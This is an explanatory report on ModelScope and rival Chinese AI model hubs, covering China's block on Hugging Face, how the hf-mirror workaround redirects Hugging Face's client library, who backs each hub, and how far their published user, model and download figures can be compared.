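# ModelScope and the Rival Chinese Hubs for Sharing AI Models

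## What a model hub is, and how the block on Hugging Face created a need for Chinese ones

ModelScope is a Chinese model hub, a website where developers publish and download trained AI models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, launched it in November 2022. China has several other hubs: OpenXLab from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wisemodel, Gitee AI, Baidu's AI Studio and the OpenI (Qizhi) community. The world's largest hub belongs to Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, but China's network filters have blocked it since 2023. Developers in China therefore use domestic hubs, virtual private networks (VPNs) that bypass the filters, or mirror sites that relay Hugging Face's files from another address.

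### From upload to download

Hubs mainly host open-weight models. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers determined by its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run under the terms of its licence. "Open-weight" implies less openness than "open source" usually does, because the licence may carry restrictions and the publisher may keep the training data and code private.

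When the American company Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, for example, it first created a repository on Hugging Face, a folder with an owner and a name, in this case meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf. It then uploaded the weights, configuration files and a model card, the page that describes the model, its intended uses and its licence. The hub records every later change as a new version, and users can request the current version or an older one. The main technical difficulty is size. This Llama 2 model has about seven billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up roughly 14 gigabytes. Version-control software designed for program code handles files that big poorly, so a hub keeps them in separate large-file storage and leaves only a short pointer in the repository.

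Users can download the files by hand from the model's page, but most use a client library, which is software that communicates with the hub for them. Hugging Face's is called huggingface_hub. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a guide to the tool that comes with the library, the package logs users in, creates repositories, uploads and downloads files, and manages the local cache, a folder on the user's own disk. LakeSail's *Hugging Face*, a documentation page for a data-processing product, notes that Hugging Face's Python tools share this cache, so a file downloaded by one is available to the others. A programmer writes one line naming a repository, and the library does the rest. The script then depends on huggingface.co even though that address doesn't appear in it.

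### Code hosts, paid services and mirrors

Three other kinds of service resemble a hub. A code host, such as GitHub or its Chinese counterpart Gitee, stores and shares the source code of software. Matsakis (2023) likened Hugging Face to GitHub in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, a report for the news site Semafor. Both offer repositories with a version history, but people keep different things in them. In *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, searched both Gitee and Hugging Face for "Llama" in October 2023. Gitee, which had 25 million repositories by then, returned about 200 results, while Hugging Face returned more than 9,000.

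A paid service that runs models keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send questions and receive answers but never hold the model, so they lose access when the service ends. Hugging Face offers both a hub and a service of this kind, but they are separate systems. Its *Environment variables*, a list of settings for the client library, gives one address for the hub and another for the service.

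A mirror relays or copies another hub's files under a different address and has no publishers of its own. In everyday usage, the term is looser. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a page from the Chinese language-processing library MindNLP, lists ModelScope, Wisemodel and Gitee AI as "mirrors" alongside hf-mirror, a true relay. The first three are hubs because they take uploads from their own publishers. The difference affects what users can download, and the page warns that no single source on its list carries every model.

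### The block and its dates

The Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet traffic at the border, blocks sites largely by domain name. When a user's computer looks up the address of a blocked site, the filter can inject a false reply. If the lookup succeeds anyway, the name appears again, unencrypted, in the first messages of the connection, and the filter can then send both sides a forged signal to end it.

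Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) built GFWeb, a system that detects these forged signals. Machines outside China send the opening packets of a connection, including a domain name, to machines the researchers control inside the country, and the same test runs in the other direction. The receiving machines are set up not to reply, so any hang-up signal must come from equipment in between. The system retests every censored domain daily. Hoang and colleagues list huggingface.co among the AI sites that became censored around 11 April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. They do not give an exact date, but Chiu (2024), who had early access to GFWeb's data for the news site Rest of World, dates the block to 7 May 2023.

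That date records when the filter began to react to the name, not how many people lost access or for how long. Users noticed the first block almost at once. L-Squared found a post of 8 May on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, whose author could not open Hugging Face, and Matsakis found complaints dating from May on the company's own forum. According to L-Squared, service resumed soon afterwards, then stopped again no later than 12 September. Interconnect, a commentator's newsletter, also dates its first sighting of the block to the middle of that month, in *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*. Hugging Face confirmed the block on 20 October, when a spokesperson told Matsakis that there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now".

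The dates are compatible because the site worked again for a time between the first block and the lasting one. The first began on 7 May, and the lasting one was in place by 12 September. The October date is only that of the company's statement. Chiu correctly describes a block that came months before the company's admission, but omits the period when access returned.

The government has not publicly explained the block. Both Matsakis and L-Squared suspected China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and require many public-facing services to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The block came in May, before the rules took effect, so they cannot explain it on their own, though the April draft might. L-Squared suggests that the authorities may also have wanted to push developers towards domestic platforms, and Hoang and colleagues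 see economic protectionism in the wider blocking of AI sites. The evidence for that motive is mostly that many new Chinese AI services entered the market shortly afterwards.

The block affected some users more than others. Researchers at companies and universities often have a legal VPN and could keep using Hugging Face, as L-Squared points out, while beginners and independent programmers often could not. One senior engineer in Beijing complained in writing to the national cybersecurity response centre, without success, that training models had become almost impossible. Firms building chatbots for the public faced another obstacle that a VPN could not remove. Draft security requirements at the time would have barred them from training on material blocked in China and from building on foundation models not filed with the regulator, which included nearly everything on Hugging Face.

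The block was still in force in mid-2026. Voidly's *Confirmed*, a page from a censorship tracker, reports a measurement from 18 June 2026 by Censored Planet, a University of Michigan project. Forged hang-up signals cut off 55 of 71 test connections for huggingface.co, compared with 58 of 71 for Instagram, which China has blocked for years. A later measurement is harder to find because the tracker had paused its live check of the site when Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* was last updated on 30 November.

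The block may also have widened to a second domain, hf.space, where Hugging Face hosts Spaces, its name for demonstrations of models. Users in a thread on the company's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, report that they can no longer reach it. One reply concedes that no formal measurement exists, so the claim is plausible but rests only on users' experience.

GitHub has fared better. GreatFire, which tests websites from inside China, found interference in one of its last three conclusive tests of a GitHub page, the latest of which was on 26 November 2026. When the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee criticised a block on GitHub in 2013, he stressed the site's importance to Chinese programmers. L-Squared says this importance spared GitHub a permanent ban, but Hugging Face had no such protection.

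### How hf-mirror works

The best-known workaround is hf-mirror, and it depends on one setting in Hugging Face's own software. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. The client library looks for one called HF_ENDPOINT, and the redirection then goes as follows:

1. The user sets HF_ENDPOINT to the mirror's address before the program loads the library. The order matters: MindNLP warns that its own library reads the variable only once, on loading.
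2. The library adopts that value as its base address. Without it, the base is huggingface.co.
3. The library adds the usual path to the base. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* gives the example of /api/models, which fetches a list of models. The path is the same whichever base comes before it.
4. The request travels to the mirror. The firewall sees the name hf-mirror.com instead of huggingface.co and lets it through, and the mirror supplies Hugging Face's files.
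5. The library saves the files in the usual cache, and the rest of the program runs unchanged.

For a single run, the whole procedure fits on one line, which HF-Mirror prints on its home page:

`HF_ENDPOINT=https://hf-mirror.com python your_script.py`

A developer who writes under the name padeoe set up HF-Mirror, which describes itself as a public-interest project and asks visitors for donations. Like a hub, it has search, rankings and a page for each model, but it has no login button. Some publishers, including Meta, require users to request permission before downloading their models. For those models, the mirror sends users to Hugging Face's official site to log in, apply and collect an access token, so users in China must get past the block once before they can download them through the mirror. Some datasets also come with download scripts containing a fixed address, which the user has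 to edit by hand.

In early 2024, padeoe documented in *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录* (notes on working around several bugs in the client library) that the standard upload command failed whenever HF_ENDPOINT pointed to the mirror. The library requested a new repository, received an address beginning with huggingface.co, and stopped with an error because the address didn't match the mirror's. Uploading from a Python script still worked, and according to an update to the notes, Hugging Face has fixed the bugs in its development version. The returned address also shows that uploads through the mirror end up in a repository on Hugging Face.

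### A setting that Hugging Face controls

The code change *Configure HF Hub URL with environment variable* introduced HF_ENDPOINT in about 2022. Hugging Face did not create it for mirrors, and its settings list for version 0.16.2 of the library describes it as a convenience for organisations with a "Private Hub", a separate copy of the site for their own use. In an early request for the variable, preserved in Lightrun's *Is it possible to make HF_ENDPOINT endpoint overridable in environment variable?*, a user remarked that it was "actually also necessary for China".

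Hugging Face later dropped the Private Hub experiment and, as padeoe reports, decided to stop publicising the HF_ENDPOINT variable while saying that it remained valid. The maintainer feared that the setting would gradually stop working because programmers new to the project would not know about it and would break it by accident. The documentation partly supports this account, since HF_ENDPOINT was first in the old settings list but is no longer first in a newer edition of Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, from November 2025.

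The variable still appears to work in recent versions. In July 2026 the guide to Pulp, an open-source system for keeping in-house copies of software packages, still told users to redirect Hugging Face's tools with it, which is good evidence but not a commitment from Hugging Face. Other changes could also cause trouble for mirrors, which have to keep up with them. For example, Apache OpenDAL, a data-access library, now downloads from Hugging Face through a newer transfer protocol called Xet unless the user chooses plain web transfer.

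hf-mirror was online in April 2026, when ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2026) loaded its front page, and it is not alone. Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* offers a near-identical service from a content-delivery network, through the same variable, and MindNLP lists another called AI快站. A user whose mirror fails can switch by changing one line. All of them would fail together if Hugging Face removed the setting or refused to serve them, and its policies may soon be in other hands: TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* relays a report of August 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the company.

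These risks are tolerable for someone who only wants to download a public model. The files are the same, the scripts need no rewriting, and a copy in the local cache keeps working whatever happens to the mirror. A publisher also needs an account, a page that customers and colleagues in China can open, and a host it can contact when something goes wrong. A mirror only relays a page from a blocked foreign site, and the publisher cannot log in to the mirror to correct that page.

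Chinese developers still use Hugging Face despite the block. Their models make up 41% of its downloads (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*), and it remains their route to users abroad. But they lacked a second hub for users in China. Providing one is a larger undertaking than running a relay on donations. A site hosted in China must register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and obtain a content provider's licence (Hoang and Feamster, 2024, *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*), and someone has to pay to store and distribute files of many gigabytes each.

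## The five rival hubs and who backs them

A hub that gives models away needs a backer to pay for it, and that backer can also set the hub's rules. Public research bodies support OpenXLab and OpenI. Baidu, the search company, runs AI Studio as part of its AI business. Gitee AI belongs to the company behind the code host Gitee, and the start-up Shizhi AI (始智AI) runs Wisemodel.

Most of these backers support a hub to further another aim. A laboratory wants other researchers to use its tools, Baidu wants programmers to learn its software, and Gitee's owner wants paying customers. The extra services on each site reflect those aims. Basic information about the hubs, including several launch dates, is patchy.

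| Hub | Operator | Money | Launch | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXLab | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Presumably the laboratory's budget | 2021 or 2022 as a family of projects; model hub unconfirmed | Laboratory releasing models in February 2026; hub unconfirmed |
| OpenI | Peng Cheng Laboratory hosts the site; formal operator unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; open by January 2024 | A user's post, no later than April 2026 |
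| AI Studio | Baidu | Presumably Baidu | Unconfirmed; open by 2020 | A directory entry of June 2026 |
| Gitee AI | The company behind OSCHINA and Gitee | Sales of model access and computing; investors unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | New developer base in Shanghai, October 2026 |
| Wisemodel | Shizhi AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

It is also unclear who may upload to each hub and what its staff review before a model appears.

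### OpenXLab: a laboratory's shared tools

OpenXLab was originally the name of a family of research software. Jin (2021), in *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab*, reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had released an "open-source platform system" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2021. The system included software for decision-making AI, which chooses actions, as a self-driving car must. The laboratory, a public body, said it aimed to cut research costs and stop institutions from paying for the same work twice.

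SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, later described OpenXLab as a system made up of three open-source platforms, OpenMMLab, OpenDILab and the newly launched OpenGVLab. OpenGVLab came with a benchmark that measures how well general-purpose vision models perform with only 10% of the usual training data. Researchers could use the platforms and the benchmark without visiting a model hub.

Accounts of the launch date differ. OpenDataLab, the laboratory's data platform, says OpenXLab was released at the 2022 conference and counts itself among the core projects. But Jin's report appeared the day after the 2021 conference opened, so the name was already in use by then. The laboratory may have relaunched a larger system a year later. Neither date shows when outside developers could first upload models.

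Much of what the laboratory shares is data. OpenDataLab publishes collections of training text and a tool that converts PDF files into text a computer can process. One collection, WanJuan 3.0, exceeds 1.2 terabytes and began with Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. The laboratory probably needs such material anyway to train its own family of models, InternLM, so sharing it adds little cost.

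The laboratory remains committed to open-weight models. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific problems, on 4 February 2026. The model has a trillion parameters divided among 512 "experts" and uses eight experts, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time. The release is weak evidence that OpenXLab is still active, because a laboratory can publish its models on any hub. OpenDataLab already keeps projects on GitCode, an outside code host, and updated one there in November 2025. If OpenXLab closed, the laboratory would lose a place to showcase its work but could still distribute it elsewhere.

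### OpenI: a hub with computers attached

OpenI, or Qizhi (启智), gives users a machine to run a model on, which a download alone does not. The idea goes back to the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020) describes the laboratory's plan to supply the AI community with computers powerful enough to train large models from scratch, plentiful but protected data, and open-source models.

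OpenI's home page, *Explore Better AI*, describes a single environment for writing code, managing data, and debugging, running and evaluating models. OpenI's beginners' course covers each of these functions, including the "cloud brain" (the laboratory's computing system), and advertises free computing. Students without expensive chips can therefore work on a model where it is stored, instead of having to find a computer large enough to run the weights.

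The Peng Cheng Laboratory's role is fairly clear, since the site runs at the laboratory's web address and hosts its Pangu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. The role of industry is less clear. The home page mentions an AI Computing Network Promotion Alliance in connection with OpenI's computing network, which suggests the alliance helps connect computing resources. It is unconfirmed whether this or any other alliance funds the community or influences its rules.

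OpenI's form for describing a model also reflects the importance of hardware. It asks publishers which type of chip the model uses, with options including NPU, GCU and MLU, the terms that the Chinese chipmakers Huawei, Enflame and Cambricon use for their AI processors. Other fields cover the model's intended use, how the publisher obtained the training data, how the model was trained, and the test results. These questions are useful, but the form alone doesn't show whether anyone checks the answers.

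In January 2024 OpenI updated its terms to ban "intranet penetration" tools, which let outsiders connect to a machine inside a private network. OpenI lends out computers for free, and a user could otherwise turn one into a public server.

People were still using those computers after Alibaba released its Qwen3-Coder model in mid-2025. A post on the blog site Zeeklog, *在openi启智社区的dcu bw1000使用llama.cpp推理 stelterlab/Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct-AWQ(失败)*, records a failed attempt to run a compressed version of the model on one of OpenI's Chinese-made processors. The chip may not have caused the failure, because llama.cpp, the program the user chose, normally needs models in a different file format.

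### AI Studio: a classroom with a model library

Baidu built AI Studio around PaddlePaddle, its framework for building and training models. Baidu's brochure *PaddlePaddle* (2020) described AI Studio as a "learning and practical training community" and listed a separate tool for working with pre-trained models, PaddleHub, which was then the nearest thing to a model library.

The site has since added more of a hub's functions. LMSpeed, a directory of AI services, lists its features as projects, datasets, courses, access to Baidu's ERNIE language models, and tools for building and deploying applications. SeekTool's *飞桨AI Studio* (2026), another directory entry, describes the site as free and mentions computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Free courses and computing make commercial sense for Baidu because programmers who learn on PaddlePaddle have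 a reason to keep using it at work, where switching frameworks means rewriting code.

AI Studio's page for ERNIE 4.5 resembles a hub's model card, with a description, a list of tasks and a field for the licence. But Baidu instructs programmers to create an access token and send their requests to a Baidu server instead of downloading the weights. The sample code uses the client library of OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, with the address changed to Baidu's, much as users of hf-mirror redirect Hugging Face's library.

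That is only one page, and AI Studio may well offer other models for download. But a hub also needs outside publishers, and AI Studio's terms for them are unconfirmed. The site's best-documented purpose is teaching, so it is safer to describe it as a classroom with a model library. Some account holders may be students who have never downloaded a model.

The hub is probably still operating. The directory SeekTool added an entry for it in June 2026, but a directory can list a site without testing whether all its services work.

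### Gitee AI: a code host that sells computing

The company behind Gitee AI had an audience of programmers long before it had a model hub. Its online community for open-source software, OSCHINA, dates from August 2008, and its code host, Gitee, has sold services to businesses since 2016. According to OSCHINA, Shenzhen AOSI Network Technology supports OSCHINA, Gitee and Gitee AI. OSCHINA's contact details list a second company, with Beijing in its name but an address in Shenzhen. It is unclear how the two companies divide the business.

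Gitee AI, now also known as Moli Fangzhou (模力方舟), earns money by running models for customers. According to the user guide for the chat program LobeChat, customers register with Gitee AI, buy credit, create an access token and enter it in LobeChat, which then sends their questions to Gitee AI's computers. LMSpeed also lists GPU rental, fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own data) and a store where developers can sell applications.

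Gitee AI specializes in Chinese chips. Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a model that runs well on those may need different software on a Chinese processor, even though its weights stay the same. Gitee AI adapts the software for customers who rent the finished service. *上海以开源平台为抓手，打造“最懂开发者的城市”* (2026), an article on the finance site 中金在线, reports that the platform supports Huawei's Ascend chips and those of two Shanghai companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. The article is promotional in tone and gives no test of speed or reliability, but LMSpeed also lists Ascend and MetaX, alongside Nvidia.

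Gitee AI is a hub as well as a paid service, as Hugging Face is. LobeChat describes it as a platform built on Git, the version-control system that also underlies Gitee, and MindNLP includes it in its list of download sources. The company earns money from popular models that customers pay to run, but an obscure research model takes up storage and earns nothing, so its publisher has less assurance that the company will keep investing in the free library.

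Gitee AI shows the clearest evidence of activity in late 2026. On 30 October its parent company opened a headquarters in Zhangjiang, a technology district of Shanghai, along with a Moli Fangzhou base for developers and startups. According to 中金在线, the company promised to open the platform's models and computing power to local businesses and to train programmers in traditional industries.

The move also brings a private hub closer to public funding. In December 2025 Shanghai announced grants of up to 20 million yuan for basic development tools and up to 5 million yuan for good open-source projects. It wants one or two internationally influential open-source communities by 2027. The city had already invited applications for recognition as an AI open-source community. The 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于征集本市 2025 年度人工智能开源社区与开源产品的通知* (2025) defined such a community as a platform offering services such as model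 libraries and datasets. Applicants needed a legal entity in Shanghai, a professional operating team and a record of holding events in the city. The company's chief executive, Xu Yong, said that incentives alone did not explain the move, citing Shanghai's industry and policies. It is unconfirmed whether the company has received a grant.

### Wisemodel: the claim to neutrality

Wisemodel presents itself as neutral, which at first seems somewhat plausible because its owner, Shizhi AI, is an independent start-up. Among the larger backers, Baidu has its own models and framework to promote, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has InternLM. A developer that competes with them might prefer to publish on a site that a rival doesn't own.

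Having no large parent company does not by itself make Wisemodel neutral. A start-up needs income or investors, and an investor may own a cloud business or a stake in a model developer. Commercial partners could also influence which models appear first in search results or on the front page. To judge the company's claim of neutrality, a publisher would need to know who owns shares in Shizhi AI, how Wisemodel ranks models and whether it charges for prominence, none of which has been confirmed.

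Wisemodel has an account on Hugging Face with two members and two small applications, both named "Wisemodel To Hf". The name suggests a tool for copying models from Wisemodel to Hugging Face, which would suit a hub that doesn't demand exclusivity. But Hugging Face had put both applications to sleep, as it does when nobody is using them, and the account had no public models or datasets. Wisemodel's own site could be busy even though this side project is inactive. The uncertainty still matters to publishers because Wisemodel is a start-up, with no laboratory or parent company to keep their files online if its money runs out.

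## How large the hubs are, and what the figures count

Published totals put ModelScope well ahead of other Chinese hubs in users and models, but confirmed figures are missing for most of its rivals. Some totals that seem to describe a rival hub cover a larger business around it, such as a code host. Size can also be measured in at least four ways, by registered users, models, downloads, or original releases from leading laboratories, and a hub that leads on one measure can trail on another.

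### What each measure shows

A registered user is an account that someone once opened, whether or not they still use it. Platforms often call these accounts "developers", which can mislead. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in November 2026 that ModelScope served more than 33 million developers, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). The research firm SlashData estimates that only about 36.5 million people worldwide write code for a living, as cited in 极客公园's *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* (2026). ModelScope's total is about nine-tenths of that number, so many of its "developers" must be students, hobbyists or duplicate accounts. GitHub has the same problem on a larger scale, with over 225 million users.

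User totals therefore count a hub's accounts, but not how many people came back or why they came. ModelScope has given away more than 100 million hours of GPU time, according to the World Internet Conference, which runs the summit where Tsai spoke. Some people may have registered for the free GPU time and never downloaded a model.

The model count is the number of public model repositories, including copies and small variants. It indicates how much choice a hub offers, but users can create thousands of entries from one popular model by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. By August 2026 developers had published 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on Hugging Face alone, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Most repositories also attract little interest. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short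 summary of a report by Hugging Face, states that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. This is a second-hand source for such a precise figure, but *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the site's public demonstrations. Only a small share of models appeared in any demonstration, and a limited set accounted for most of the links between models and demonstrations.

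Downloads are closer to actual use, but they count file transfers, not people. A server that downloads a model every time it restarts can add hundreds to the total, while a researcher who uses one saved copy for a year may add only one. Totals also favour small models, which are easier to download and run. Wang and colleagues warn that downloads, reuse in new models and use in applications are different kinds of impact, so one cannot be used to measure another. No total download figure has been confirmed for ModelScope or the other Chinese hubs.

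Original releases, the new models that laboratories publish themselves, are probably the best guide to whether users can rely on a hub for important models, but they are also the hardest to count. Whoever counts them has to decide which laboratories are "leading" and whether a model in six sizes is one release or six. Alibaba, for example, counts more than 470 Qwen models. Laboratories also publish the same model on several hubs, so its presence on one doesn't show that they prefer that hub.

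Lists of publishers are available for this measure, but confirmed totals are not. The World Internet Conference names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Tencent among the publishers on ModelScope, along with two organisations that have their own hubs, Baidu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Smaller hubs also receive such releases. In *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, 赵 (2026) reported that six models, including two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had arrived within a month on the AI community of SCNet, China's national supercomputing network.

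### The latest figures

ModelScope had 16 million users and 70,000 models on 30 June 2025. By March 2026 it had 25 million users and 170,000 models, according to Alibaba Cloud figures in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), whose title mistranslates ModelScope's Chinese name. In July, 沈积慧's report for the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, *全球顶级的开源模型为什么都在杭州？为什么是杭州？* (2026), gave more than 29 million users and 220,000 models. Together with Tsai's 33 million in November, these figures imply growth of roughly a million users a month for well over a year. Alibaba, which has an interest in reporting large numbers, is the stated source of the first and last figures.

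The model count is less certain than the user count. China Economic Net's *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (2026), published on 7 November, reports "more than 120,000" models along with the 33 million users. That is 100,000 below the July figure and below even the March figure. The article does not explain the difference, so the size of ModelScope's library is uncertain by a factor of almost two.

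Gitee's 20 million users are registered with its code host. 沈积慧, who reports the figure, describes Gitee as a code-hosting platform second only to GitHub that also serves 420,000 businesses, and adds that ModelScope is overtaking it. An older OSCHINA company page credits Gitee with 13.5 million members and 36 million projects, and lists Gitee AI as a separate product with no user total. Some people who store code on Gitee may never have opened Gitee AI, so the newspaper's comparison is between a model hub and a code host.

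Baidu's totals may have a similar problem, because it is unconfirmed whether they count AI Studio account holders or everyone who uses PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework. Programmers can install PaddlePaddle without joining AI Studio, so a total for the framework would not show how many people have AI Studio accounts.

For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. In the trade newspaper 中国电子报, 陈 and 贺 (2026) cited China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as saying that "national-level" open-source AI communities had more than 11 million users and over 70,000 models. The ministry probably meant AtomGit, a state-supported platform for sharing code and models.

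| Hub | Registered users | Model count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Over 33 million (November 2026) | Over 220,000 (July 2026); "more than 120,000" (November 2026) | Xinhua; 沈积慧; China Economic Net |
| "National-level", probably AtomGit | Over 11 million (reported August 2026) | Over 70,000 (reported August 2026) | 陈 and 贺 |
| Gitee AI | — | — | — |
| AI Studio | — | — | — |
| OpenXLab | — | — | — |
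| OpenI | — | — | — |
| Wisemodel | — | — | — |
| hf-mirror | — | None of its own; relays Hugging Face's | — |
| Hugging Face | Over 18 million (September 2026) | Over 3 million (September 2026) | Huang |

A dash means that the figure is unconfirmed, though the hub may well publish one. Hubs with far fewer than a million users can still matter to a city government. When Shanghai invited applications from AI open-source communities in 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会) required general communities to have 10,000 registered developers and those in a specialised field, such as robotics, to have 1,000.

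### Models per user

In July ModelScope had about 7.6 models for every thousand users (220,000 models and 29 million users). Hugging Face had about 167 in September (3 million models and 18 million users), about 22 times as many.

Derivative models explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Hugging Face's Qwen derivatives alone number more than two-thirds of ModelScope's July total. Wang and colleagues counted 2.56 million model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026 and 741,419 links from a model to the one it was built on, so at most 29% of the repositories named a parent model. If the same share held in September, removing those repositories would still leave Hugging Face with nearly 120 models per thousand users. Some publishers don't name the parent, so the true share of derivatives could be higher.

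Hugging Face also started earlier, and the two hubs may attract different people. ModelScope hosts nearly 23,000 AI applications and over 5,500 MCP services, which connect models to outside tools, so a user can be active there without publishing a model. The hubs may also count models differently. Both 沈积慧 and the World Internet Conference describe ModelScope's models as "high-quality", which could be praise or mean that the total excludes some models.

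The ratio doesn't show whether ModelScope's users are less active or its models less useful. Most people on a hub probably never publish anything, so the average describes very few of them. The ratio also depends heavily on the disputed model count. ModelScope's rose from 4.4 in June 2025 to 6.8 in March 2026 and 7.6 in July, but the November figures would lower it to 3.6.

### Why subtraction does not give ModelScope's downloads

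In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads worldwide. Hugging Face reported 2.045 billion on its site in 2026. The difference is 955 million, which looks like an estimate of Qwen's downloads from ModelScope.

The two totals may not cover the same period. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that the 3 billion had accumulated "in the past six months". China Daily described it a day later as the cumulative total on all platforms. The answer changes with the reading:

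- If the total is cumulative, Hugging Face's earlier downloads also have to come off. Qwen already had 700 million there in January 2026, according to an earlier report in China Daily (2026). Hugging Face's share is then about 2.75 billion, which leaves roughly 250 million for every other platform.
- If the total covers only six months, Hugging Face's figure covers too long a period, because it starts in January. The part to subtract is smaller than 2.045 billion, and the remainder is more than 955 million.

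The cumulative reading is more likely. Under the other reading, Qwen would have had at least 3.7 billion downloads by August and been adding about 500 million a month, which would have taken it close to 5 billion by early November, when Xinhua reported "over 4 billion". Even if the remainder were certain, it would combine downloads from all the other platforms, so ModelScope's share would still be unknown. It would also cover only Qwen, a single family of models from the company that owns ModelScope.

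In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of a year's downloads to Chinese models. This figure is sometimes wrongly given as a share of models. 陈 and 贺 correctly report it as a share of downloads, but then call China the platform's largest supplier of open models, which doesn't follow. It is also unclear which downloads the percentage is based on. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Together with China's 41%, that would leave less than a tenth for the United States and everyone else, so the 41% may cover only downloads that Hugging Face could assign to a country. Either way, the figure measures demand for Chinese models on an American hub, not the size of any Chinese hub.

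### Who the 11 million users are

Xinhua's November article reports that ModelScope has 33 million developers and that China's "national-level AI open-source communities" have 11 million users. The 11 million cannot include ModelScope's developers, since ModelScope alone has three times that many. That figure came from the MIIT official Tao Qing and was in print by 11 August, at least 12 weeks before Xinhua repeated it.

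Tao did not name a community in the remarks that 陈 and 贺 report. The original Chinese may refer to only one, because Chinese nouns don't normally mark the plural and Xinhua's translators had to choose between singular and plural. AtomGit is the most likely candidate. On 19 October another MIIT official, Wei Wei, listed building "the AI open-source community AtomGit" among the ministry's achievements, according to 看点时报's *国新办新闻发布会｜工信部提及AtomGit* (2026). 0dev's *China's MIIT Unveils Action Plan to Support AI Startups and AtomGit Ecosystem*, an anonymous summary of a ministry plan, also calls AtomGit the national platform, but it is weak evidence.

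The description could also fit other platforms. SCNet has "national" in its Chinese name. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) called AI Huanxin, led by the telecom operator China Mobile, a "major national open innovation platform". However, the article names the agency that supervises state-owned companies as the platform's guide, not MIIT. The link to AtomGit is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed inference.

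Many of AtomGit's 11 million users may be users of a code host, as with Gitee. The OpenAtom Foundation, an open-source organisation, launched AtomGit's AI community on 28 October 2025 with partners including Alibaba Cloud and the programmers' network CSDN, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). Eleven million people is a lot for a new model hub to attract in about nine months. However, GitCode, a code host that draws on CSDN's members, has announced that it will merge fully with AtomGit, and its existing accounts could make up much of the total.

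### In what sense ModelScope is the largest

Xinhua and China Economic Net both call ModelScope China's largest open-source AI community without naming a measure. Among the Chinese hubs with confirmed totals, it has the most registered users. It also has the most models, since even the lower count of 120,000 is well above the 70,000 on the "national-level" platform. ModelScope has more accounts than Hugging Face, if the two count them in the same way, but Hugging Face's library is between 14 and 25 times larger, depending on which ModelScope count is right.

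The evidence doesn't support ranking the Chinese hubs by downloads. ModelScope has an impressive list of publishers and is plausibly the largest hub by original releases, but this is unproven without comparable counts for its rivals.

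## Why ModelScope leads in China, and where its lead stops

Alibaba and the open-source committee of the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computer scientists, launched ModelScope in November 2022, six months before Hugging Face was first blocked in China. ModelScope was already running when the block left Chinese developers needing a domestic hub. But so was Baidu's AI Studio, and the block gave every Chinese hub the same opportunity to attract users.

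### What ModelScope offers

ModelScope works much like Hugging Face. The developer pickuma, in *ModelScope Review*, spent a week downloading, running and fine-tuning models there, and found the Python library, download method and model page layout familiar. The site also offers nearly 30,000 datasets, free GPU time and tools for building applications, according to *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ModelScope's own report, released through the World Internet Conference. The report overstates the difference between the two sites when it contrasts ModelScope's hands-on work with developers and Hugging Face's focus on hosting files, since Hugging Face does much more than host files.

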